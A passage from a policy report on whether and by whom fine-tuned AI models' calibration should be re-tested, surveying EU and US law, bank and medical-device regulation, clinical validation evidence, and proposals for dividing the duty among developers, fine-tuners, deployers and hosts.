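Suppose C uses sensitive alarms for patients with a risk score of at least 10%. Before the update, A gave a certain patient a score of 12%. Now it gives 8%, which is closer to the patient's true risk. C therefore moves the patient to the less sensitive alarms, even though its developer chose the 10% threshold based on the old scores. So improving one system's calibration can make another system less safe, and re-testing System A alone would show only the improvement.

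Article 72 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to monitor, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems. The vendor of System C would have to watch for such effects, but it may not know that A has changed. CERRE notes that the Act contains few procedures for companies to tell one another about modifications. The hospital may be the only organisation that knows how the four systems are connected.

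### Who takes over the provider's duties

Article 25 decides who is responsible when someone other than the original provider changes a system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the amended text, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name on the system
- makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

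If the hospital fine-tuned the supplier's fracture tool on its own reports, it could become the provider under the second rule and take on all the testing and documentation duties that follow. The third rule can apply without any technical change. In another of CERRE's examples, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to produce ranked shortlists of job applicants. The company only wrote a prompt, but it becomes a provider because it gave the system a new purpose. It could learn little from a calibration figure for the chat system about how well the system ranks applicants.

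The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. A known tendency to overconfidence would be an obvious limitation to disclose. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

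Under a separate rule, companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union amended this rule in 2026 to mention AI models, and authorities can now fine companies that break it. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

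This could strengthen fine-tuners' position. If accuracy includes calibration, a provider that tunes a model through a host could argue that it needs token probabilities, or some other confidence signal, to meet its own obligations. The argument would be weaker if the provider could get an adequate signal by asking the model the same question several times. The rule is hard to apply to open-weight models, because developers often don't know who uses their models and the Act doesn't specify whether a standard licence can serve as the written agreement.

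### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance while it is in use, and to check whether it still meets the requirements. This duty is the Act's best basis for repeated calibration tests because it applies whether or not anyone classifies a change as substantial. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included accuracy at each level of confidence, many providers would probably measure it.

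The supplier of the fracture tool depends on the hospital to report missed fractures. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the hospital, to use and monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, report to the provider. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

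The deployer's duty therefore depends on what the instructions cover. A hospital must check 50 high-confidence reports a month against a radiologist's reading if the instructions require it, but has no clear duty to check confidence if they don't mention it, even if its staff rely on the scores every day. Banks also have an exception, under which they meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

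Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that the duty to report serious incidents follows the same timetable as the other high-risk rules. A calibration failure in a high-risk system therefore doesn't trigger these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

### When a fine-tuner is liable as a manufacturer

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies sooner, covering products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but does not cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

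The hospital's supplier is a manufacturer in the ordinary sense, because it develops the fracture tool and sells it under its own name. The special rule for modifiers matters more if the hospital, or a contractor, later fine-tunes the tool. Under Article 8(2), a person who changes an existing product counts as its manufacturer if three conditions hold:

1. The modification is substantial.
2. It took place outside the original manufacturer's control.
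3. The modifier then makes the product available on the market or puts it into service.

If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies, so the AI Act's definition may matter here too. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning could meet that test if it made the tool confidently miss fractures in children, but would not if it only changed the layout of the tool's reports.

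The condition about control is harder to apply. A modification remains within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. If the supplier offers a tuning feature and tells hospitals how to use it, a court might find that it consented to the result, and the supplier could remain liable. It is less clear whether a general licence to modify a model amounts to consent to every modification, and courts will have to decide.

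The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A patient whose fracture went untreated could claim under it, but someone who lost a mortgage because the bank's model misread a payslip would have to rely on other law.

Calibration tests could become important evidence in these cases. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a false accuracy declaration could help a patient show that the product did not meet such requirements.

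A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product its modification did not affect. That is fairly easy to show for a machine with a new motor, but fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour on almost any input. A hospital relying on this defence would probably need test results from before and after the fine-tuning.

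## What US rules and sector regulators require

The US has no general law requiring anyone to re-test a model after fine-tuning. Federal guidance recommends re-testing, but it is voluntary. Colorado's new AI law will require companies to give notice of important changes but not to test them. Bank regulators recommend checks much like a calibration re-test, but their guidance excludes generative AI. Medical device law is stricter because it requires government review of some changes before sale, though many hospital tools may fall outside it.

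### NIST's voluntary guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework advises organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, to document how far those results generalise, and to monitor the system in use, including any pre-trained model inside it.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, advises organisations that fine-tune a third party's model to reassess their risk measurements afterwards. This advice is for the fine-tuner, not the base developer. The profile also recommends documenting how the model was adapted, and notes that access to the untuned version helps show which effects came from the tuning. A calibration re-test runs both models for the same reason.

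The profile doesn't specify which measurements to repeat. It lists confabulation, its term for false content that a model presents confidently, as a risk. Calibration is relevant to that risk, but the profile sets no metric, sample size or tolerance for it. A fine-tuner could repeat only its tests for harmful content and reasonably believe it had followed the advice.

Both documents are voluntary, but a state can give them some legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to companies that find a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with the profile.

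### State laws in California and New York

Two California laws in force since January 2026 treat fine-tuning very differently. SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risks, applies to developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. The tuning run in the previous section, on 2,000 examples, used about 700 million times fewer operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets developers of the largest models, so it won't apply to ordinary fine-tuners either.

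California's AB 2013 has no such threshold. It covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and it expressly counts fine-tuning that materially changes performance as a substantial modification. But it only requires them to publish a summary of their training data. It also doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so it wouldn't cover the fracture tool, and it probably doesn't cover a bank's internal system either.

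New York City lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it doesn't check whether the tool's confidence matches its accuracy. Retuning the tool doesn't trigger a new audit, so an employer could retune it the day after an audit and not need another for a year.

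### Colorado's duty to give notice

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that came closer to requiring a re-test, but the state repealed it weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The law would have required companies using high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Each assessment would have included the metrics used to evaluate the system's performance.

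The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as lending, employment and housing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

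The new law distinguishes changes to a system's purpose from changes to its performance. The table compares its two definitions with California's.

| Law | What counts as a change | What the change triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "substantially modified" version of a very large model, which the law doesn't define | A new transparency report from the developer |
| California AB 2013 | An update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning | A summary of the training data |
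| Colorado, "intentional and substantial modification" | A deliberate change that materially alters the system's use | Notice to deployers; whoever makes the change may become a developer |
| Colorado, "material update" | A new version, including new model parameters, that is likely to materially affect relevant performance or the stated use | Notice to deployers |

Fine-tuning would usually be a material update at most in Colorado, because most fine-tuning doesn't change a system's purpose. Suppose a vendor retunes a system that a lender uses to score applicants, and the share of correct answers above the lender's cut-off falls from 90% to 80%. That change in performance is relevant to the system's use, so the vendor must tell the lender within a reasonable time if it knows or reasonably should know that such a change is likely.

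The law doesn't require the vendor to test whether calibration has changed. A vendor that never measures it might argue that it didn't know, but the phrase "reasonably should know" weakens that excuse, because researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning changes a model's confidence. The vendor also has to give instructions for monitoring the system and disclose its known limitations, which don't include overconfidence that nobody has measured.

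A lender that fine-tunes a model only for its own use doesn't count as a developer. It must still notify consumers and keep records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for three years. The bank in the running example may avoid even these duties, because the law excludes clerical uses and narrow data processing that don't materially influence a decision. This is open to dispute, as it is under EU law.

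The disclosure duties mostly don't affect developers of base models. They apply only when a company has marketed, configured, contracted or licensed its technology for consequential decisions. A general-purpose model such as Llama 3.1 8B doesn't become covered just because a lender builds on it.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, so a lender that loses money because a vendor failed to report an update can't sue under this law and would have to rely on its contract. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general takes action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated, or the attorney general considers a fix impossible.

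### What bank regulators advise

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It was the main US guidance on banks' models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The new guidance is mainly intended for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

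The guidance describes three parts of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether its outputs match what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether it still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

Outcomes analysis can include a calibration test. Suppose a bank buys a conventional model that predicts a 5% default rate for a group of borrowers, and 8% of them default. The bank would compare the gap with limits it had set and, if the gap was too large, consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model. It would normally validate the model before first use. If an urgent need made that impossible, it would restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely until it was validated.

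A bank that buys a model from a vendor still needs to validate it. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still advises the bank to understand how the model works and check it against outcomes. The bank can hire someone else to do this. If it customises the model, it should document and justify the adjustments and evaluate them as part of validation. For a conventional model, this is close to the re-test a fine-tuner would do.

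The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. A team that tuned a model and then approved its own calibration test wouldn't meet that standard. The bank could have a separate team choose the test cases and set the tolerance.

Banks are under less pressure to follow this advice than they used to be. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the 2026 version lets the timing depend on the model and how it changes. The 2026 version also states that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

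### Why a tuned language model falls outside the guidance

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because these technologies are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore doesn't cover the bank's tuned version of Llama, even though it covers simpler models with similar problems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

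The scope of the exclusion is unclear. A company can tune a language model to output only "approve" or "decline" and use the token probability as a risk score. The guidance doesn't specify whether the exclusion depends on the underlying model, which is generative, or on the bank's use of it as a classifier. A careful bank would validate such a model like any other scoring model.

A language model's extraction errors can also come under review indirectly. If the bank feeds extracted incomes into a conventional credit model, the guidance covers the credit model and treats input quality as part of its risk. Someone validating the credit model should therefore check how often the extracted incomes are wrong. But errors in 12 of every 60 accepted figures might not stand out in the credit model's overall results, so validating that model is a poor substitute for testing the extraction directly.

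The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to generative tools. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, gives examiners a framework for assessing those tools. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general, including ordinary systems. In a footnote, the OCC explains that the framework is meant more for generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other models.

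The framework bases the level of control on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By that logic, the bank should test its model more carefully if no one reviews high scores than if a loan officer checks every figure.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may look for. A bank may reassess each use before deployment and after a material change, and adapt its validation to the frequency of model changes and the extent of third-party reliance. Monitoring may cover rare but serious failures as well as average performance. Re-testing calibration would be consistent with these practices, but the framework creates no new expectations. An examiner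 could ask the bank for results from tests run after fine-tuning, but couldn't cite the framework as a rule requiring them.

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC (2026) proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September, so federal expectations about vendors may change.

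### A binding rule on credit scores

Regulation B, an older federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a lender use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only in a credit scoring system that meets certain statistical standards. The lender must periodically revalidate the system and adjust it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

The rule also covers scoring systems that a lender gets from someone else. A lender that can't at first validate such a system on its own customers must do so once it has enough lending experience. A system that fails no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it still works well for others. The rule thus makes validity depend on where a model is used, and it makes the lender responsible for validation.

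However, the rule doesn't cover the bank's extraction model, which doesn't score applicants, and a lender that leaves age out of its scoring doesn't need to meet the standard. The rule also refers to predictive ability without specifying calibration, so a score that ranked borrowers correctly but understated every default rate by half might pass.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before their manufacturers can sell them. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer needs another review if it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily be such a change, so a manufacturer that retrained every quarter might need four reviews a year.

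In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to avoid this by having the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, much as EU law lets providers plan changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The example shows what each part might contain if the fracture tool were an FDA-regulated device.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies | Example |
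|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends to make | Retune every quarter on new reports of the same kind |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and release updates | Test 670 new reports; release only if the interval for accuracy above the cut-off lies wholly above 85% |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | Check whether several small updates together make the tool overconfident on children's reports |

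The plan lets the manufacturer release an update without another review only if the update follows the plan and passes the tests. The ordinary rules apply to any change the plan doesn't cover. For example, extending the tool from adults to children would probably need a new review if the original authorisation covered only adults.

These plans show that a regulator can approve a re-test, including its pass mark, before anyone has the results. But the FDA's guidance doesn't require a calibration measure in every plan, so a plan could test only overall accuracy.

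### When a hospital changes the tool

A change control plan belongs to the manufacturer. It can allow updates that differ between hospitals, but a hospital that retunes the tool on its own initiative isn't carrying out that plan.

FDA rules define a "remanufacturer" as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. A remanufacturer takes on many of a manufacturer's duties. Fine-tuning a fracture-detection tool could qualify, since it can change which fractures the tool misses. The FDA exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice, but it is less clear how far this exemption covers a large hospital that retunes software for hundreds of doctors. A hospital planning to do so should ask the FDA or the manufacturer first.

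The fracture tool might not count as a medical device under US law. Federal law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that reads written radiology reports and highlights the relevant sentence might qualify for this exclusion.

If the exclusion applies, the supplier needs no FDA review and no change control plan. Colorado's law wouldn't apply in most cases either, because it largely exempts healthcare providers covered by federal health privacy law and the companies that provide services to them. The hospital's best protection would then be its contract with the supplier.

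### How prediction models fare in new hospitals

Hospitals have used statistical prediction models for much longer than they have used language models, and researchers have often found that a model that performs well at one hospital doesn't perform as well at another. A well-known example is a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. Its score warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

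*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and its calibration was poor.

At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about one alert in eight was correct. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of all cases. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected a much more useful warning system.

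Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had developed the model using billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The same problem can affect a language model if the supplier and the hospital disagree about what counts as a fracture. A local test should therefore use the hospital doctors' definition.

Calibration can also fail simply because a condition is less common in the new hospital. Suppose a model is calibrated where a share $\pi_A$ of patients have sepsis, and a second hospital has a share $\pi_B$. If patients with sepsis look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, the correct odds for a given patient change by a fixed factor:

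$$\text{odds}_B = \text{odds}_A \times \frac{\pi_B/(1-\pi_B)}{\pi_A/(1-\pi_A)}$$

If sepsis affects 14% of patients in the first hospital and 7% in the second, a patient scored at 30% in the second hospital has a risk of about 17%. The model still ranks patients as well as before, so its AUROC stays the same, but its percentages are too high.

### The case for testing at every hospital

Youssef and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that a good result at one outside hospital doesn't show that a model will work at another. Patients, equipment, treatment and record-keeping vary between hospitals and change over time. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals.

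The main difficulty is collecting enough cases. Riley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 2,860 stays to find 200 cases. Michigan Medicine had that many stays in less than a month, but a hospital with 3,000 stays a year would need almost the whole year. By then, its patients or the model might have changed. Small hospitals can pool their results, but pooling can hide a problem at one of them.

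### How far the comparison with language models goes

The clinical evidence applies most directly to language models that choose between fixed answers. If a supplier tunes the fracture tool on reports of which 30% describe a fracture, but only 10% of a hospital's reports do, the calculation above applies in the same way. The tool's percentages could be too high at the hospital even if the supplier calibrated it perfectly on its own data.

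The case for a new test is stronger after fine-tuning than it was in the sepsis study. Michigan Medicine tested the same model on different patients, whereas a fine-tuner changes the model and often also uses it on different questions. For conventional models, the bank guidance on customised vendor products is a closer parallel because it covers both kinds of change.

A language model's confidence is harder to define than a sepsis score. The sepsis model always produces the same kind of number, so two hospitals can compare results fairly easily. To compare results from the same tuned language model, they would first have to agree on a confidence signal, a prompt and, for free-text reports, what counts as a correct answer.

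Labels can be more reliable for language models that extract information than for models that predict events. When a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early, they may prevent the sepsis, and the useful alert then looks like a false alarm. But whether a written report describes a fracture doesn't depend on what the hospital does next. A bank can also check an extracted income against the payslip on the same day, without waiting years to see whether the borrower defaults.

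## Which party should bear the duty

The fine-tuner should normally re-test a model before supplying it to anyone else. The deployer should make sure that a valid test exists before it relies on the model's confidence instead of checking its answers. The base developer and the host should give the fine-tuner and the deployer what they need to run the test. A company that is both fine-tuner and deployer, like the bank, should bear the duty alone. No law described above assigns the duty this clearly, so this section assigns it based on who can prevent the harm and how much effort that would take.

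### Five tests for placing the duty

The economics of accident law offers a principle for this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes it from Shavell (1987): liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm most cheaply. If several parties could each reduce it, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party a reason to do too little. For calibration, this suggests five questions:

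1. Who caused the change in calibration?
2. Who has the access and data that a re-test needs?
3. Who can test most cheaply?
4. Who can correct the fault?
5. Who exposes other people to harm by relying on the scores?

The answers often point to different companies. Who should run the test depends mostly on access and cost, but who should be held responsible if no one runs it depends mostly on cause and exposure. The bank can pay a consultant to run its test, but the bank still acts on the scores.

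A duty also does little good if its holder can't carry it out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that some software providers have pushed risk management onto their users, which can weaken it when the users lack practical control. Whoever must re-test the model therefore needs a right to access its scores.

### The base developer

The argument for giving the duty to the base developer is mainly about cost. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue for regulating general-purpose models at the source because the developer has the most technical capacity and can usually act most cheaply. One company then does the work instead of a thousand. For example, if a developer's reinforcement learning makes a chat model overconfident, the developer can correct the problem once for all its customers.

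Testing the original model can't replace testing the tuned ones. If 1,000 suppliers each need 1,170 labelled answers, someone has to label 1.17 million, and a developer that took over the work would first have to collect cases from every supplier. *Regulating AI Agents* gives better examples of risks to handle in the original model, such as reproducing sensitive training data. One safeguard against that can serve every customer, whereas each customer's calibration depends on its own questions.

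The developer can still do the shared part of the work by measuring its released chat model, publishing the prompts and test questions, and keeping that version available. A supplier could then repeat the published test before tuning. If it got a different figure, it would know that something in its own setup was wrong. This supports making Meta responsible for figures about Llama, but not for figures about the hospital's fracture tool.

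Making the developer liable for downstream accidents might not improve safety either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that charges by the token. In this model, liability can raise or lower customers' investment in safety, depending on the form of the accident costs. In one case, investment and profits stay the same and only the provider's fees go up. Meta doesn't charge for Llama downloads, so it has no fee to raise and might instead tighten the licence or release fewer models.

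### The fine-tuner

The fine-tuner chose the training data, the number of passes and the learning rate, all of which can affect calibration. It can also retrain the model or correct its scores. With open-weight models, it has both the original and the tuned version, so it can compare them before the tuned one reaches customers and can do harm.

But many fine-tuners are small and may lack the staff or cases for a proper test. Those that fine-tune through a hosting provider may not have access to token probabilities. A duty designed for a large software company could drive a five-person supplier out of the market.

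This objection is weaker for calibration than for most AI safety testing. The tester needs only answers, scores and labels, and the full test takes about 39 hours of labelling. Preparing training data can take about a hundred times as long. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites a report that Thomson Reuters spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning. A small supplier would spend much less time on its data, but it could still set some labelled examples aside for the test. It may lack its customer's cases, but the customer can supply those.

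### The deployer

The deployer knows how it will use the scores, sets the cut-off and decides which answers go unchecked. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that a regulated firm using AI, such as a bank, should remain primarily responsible. Developers and companies that adapt the model should share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The paper is about AI agents that act without human approval, but a bank that accepts a model's figures automatically is in a similar position. Microsoft, which hosts such models, funded the research.

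Reed and colleagues also give the best argument against leaving the whole duty to the deployer. Suppliers may keep known risks confidential or not realise they have created any, and some risks appear only when several companies' components work together. A hospital may not know that its supplier has retrained the model.

A hospital can find out that a model is overconfident without knowing why. It can compare the model's high-confidence answers with a radiologist's reading and stop relying on its confidence scores if they turn out to be wrong. But it can't retrain the supplier's model, so it makes sense for the hospital to check the product locally while the supplier remains responsible for fixing it.

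### The host

A host runs tuned models for thousands of customers and already tests some of them for harmful content. Requiring a few hosts to add an automatic calibration test would be easier to enforce than requiring every customer to run one. The host could be responsible for running the test correctly, but the customer would have to supply the labelled cases and decide whether the result was good enough. This arrangement would not cover models that customers run themselves.

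The customer also needs assurance that the host is still serving the model the customer tested. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets customers verify that a cloud provider ran the fine-tuning and inference they paid for. One aim is to detect silent reductions in quality. If a host switched to a compressed copy to save money, calibration could get worse without the customer noticing. Only the host can prevent such a change or give notice of it, so the host should have the duty to do so, whatever testing the customer agrees to do.

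### Hacker and Holweg's shared system

Hacker and Holweg, a law professor and a professor of operations management, propose dividing testing between the model's developer and the company that modifies it. The developer would test the original model on standard benchmarks and document the results. The modifying company would test the adapted version in its intended setting, with measures suited to that use. Hacker and Holweg also recommend running the same tests on both versions and analysing the differences.

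Someone must keep the original model so that it can be compared with the tuned version when something goes wrong. In one example, a company tunes another company's chatbot to assess whether people qualify for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates against some of them. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its developer is ultimately responsible. If only the tuned version does, the fault probably lies in the tuning data. If both contributed, both companies may be liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either.

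The same comparison can trace the source of a calibration fault. Suppose 360 of 400 answers above the bank's cut-off were right before tuning and 320 of 400 were right afterwards. The drop is ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fifteen, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the prompts and settings were the same, the tuning probably caused it.

Now suppose only 320 of 400 were right both before and after fine-tuning. Read literally, the rule would make Meta responsible, although Meta never claimed that Llama's scores were reliable on mortgage documents. This could happen often, since all six chat models in the comparison described earlier were overconfident before any customer modified them. Under Hacker and Holweg's own limit on liability, developers generally don't answer for risks that arise only from a customer's use, unless they failed to give adequate instructions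 or warnings about known limitations. Meta should therefore answer for a false calibration claim or an undisclosed known fault, and the bank for relying on scores it never tested.

Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models to preserve the evidence. A developer that didn't deposit its model could face a legal presumption that the original was at fault, which the developer could rebut with documentation or by showing evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. The presumption would need new legislation. For calibration, the repository would be most useful when a host retires the original before its tuned versions, as Microsoft does.

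### Which changes should trigger a test

Hacker and Holweg consider several ways to decide when a modification is substantial. One is to treat all fine-tuning as substantial unless tests show that the risks haven't materially changed. They think this fits the AI Act's logic but would burden small companies. Another is to look only at computing power, using the one-third threshold that the European Commission has since adopted as an indicator. This is simple, but it misses small tuning runs that change a model's behaviour a great deal.

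They prefer to combine the threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of how a change could affect everyone involved. A modification is substantial if it crosses the threshold or if the scan finds a major risk. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. For the bank, a wrong income figure could cost someone a mortgage, and 12 of every 60 accepted figures might be wrong. The loan officers would never see those 12, which is a strong reason to test.

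If the scan shows that the modification is substantial, the modifier would have to carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release. If the modification is minor, the modifier would have to analyse the consequences internally and document the change, but wouldn't have to test the model before release. It would still be subject to ordinary liability law.

Hacker and Holweg's classification would leave too many models unchecked for calibration. They consider tuning on well-curated industrial data generally low-risk, but harmless data can still damage calibration, as chemistry questions did in the experiment by Prashant and colleagues. A search for dangerous content in the training data would not have predicted that damage. Hacker and Holweg do classify reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial, which fits the evidence that it can make a model's confidence more extreme.

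Another option is to measure the change in behaviour directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares this with proxies such as the amount of compute and data used in the modification. Direct measurement is more informative, but it can't serve as the trigger for a calibration test, because someone would have to run the test to find out whether it was necessary.

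Companies can also design their changes to avoid triggering the duty. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer might choose prompting over fine-tuning so that it can argue the modification isn't substantial. Prompts can change measured confidence too, so a duty that applied only to fine-tuning would miss some of the same faults.

A better trigger would be to add one question to the consequence scan, on whether anyone will act on the model's confidence without checking the answer. If someone will, the modifier should re-test after any change to the model or prompt, however little compute it used. A calibration test is usually unnecessary when people check the answers, as with a tool that drafts letters for a person to edit.

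### Relief for small firms

Hacker and Holweg would let small and medium-sized firms that mainly customise existing models rely on consequence scanning, codes of conduct and documentation templates instead of the full set of tests. These firms' liability for harm would stay the same.

The lighter paperwork is sensible, but a small supplier needs as many test answers as a large one to get the same precision, and a missed fracture harms a patient just as much whatever the supplier's size. Liability gives the supplier some reason to test even if it isn't required to, but less if it has little money to pay damages or if patients can't prove what went wrong.

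Relief for small suppliers should therefore reduce the cost of testing more than it reduces the quality. A small supplier could begin with the 13-hour test of answers above the cut-off and state that it hasn't tested rare groups. Several hospitals could contribute cases, or a public body could provide the software. Hosts and base developers could also supply some of the tools, since the same code works for everyone.

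### The argument for acting through developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is more cautious about placing legal duties on fine-tuners. It focuses mainly on dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and a fine-tuner might remove that protection.

One argument against placing the duty on those who fine-tune models is the number of companies and individuals a regulator would have to supervise. The model-sharing website Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms might leave the market because of compliance costs, or ignore the rules because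 they don't expect to be caught. Some would also lack the access needed to find or fix the risks they had created.

Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and fine-tuners, and legal duties for the original developers alone. Developers could screen customers, monitor or limit modifications, and leave a safety margin in their evaluations in case later tuning makes a model more capable. Regulators would watch for harm from modified models and add targeted duties for fine-tuners if necessary. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures for developers would be impractical for open models.

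The targeted duties they sketch address a different problem. Those duties would cover a fine-tuner only if the original model is already regulated and the fine-tuner either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or has other reason to believe the modification could create unacceptable risk. The fracture tool's supplier has not changed the safeguards and would probably see no such risk, so it would escape the duties even if its model were badly overconfident.

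Upstream measures such as safety margins and customer screening also work poorly for calibration. A safety margin works when the developer knows which direction of error to guard against, but fine-tuning can make a model either overconfident or underconfident. If Meta lowered all of Llama's confidence scores as a precaution, it could make them too low for a customer whose fine-tuned model was already well calibrated. Screening customers wouldn't help either, because the customer fine-tuning the model isn't trying to misuse it.

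Enforcement is easier for calibration, at least when a company sells the tuned model. A hospital buying the model wants reliable scores and can refuse to pay without a test record, so a regulator doesn't need to inspect every fine-tuner. The large number of fine-tuners is a strong reason not to make everyone who uploads a model register and test it, but a weak reason to exempt companies that sell tuned models or act on their scores.

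Some of the voluntary guidance that Williams and colleagues propose would suit calibration well. They want developers to recommend benchmarks and methods for testing modified models, identify versions clearly and warn customers about risky modifications. These steps would make a fine-tuner's re-test easier without requiring the developer to run it.

### How a rule can shift effort between firms

A duty on one company can change what the others do. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer and a fine-tuner that first agree how to share revenue. The developer then invests in the model's performance. Depending on costs and revenue, the fine-tuner may improve the model further, sell it as is, or stay out of the market.

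The model treats performance as a single number, assumes everyone knows the costs, and includes no regulation. In practice, a supplier could work hard on accuracy and do nothing about calibration, especially if customers pay for accuracy and can't see calibration.

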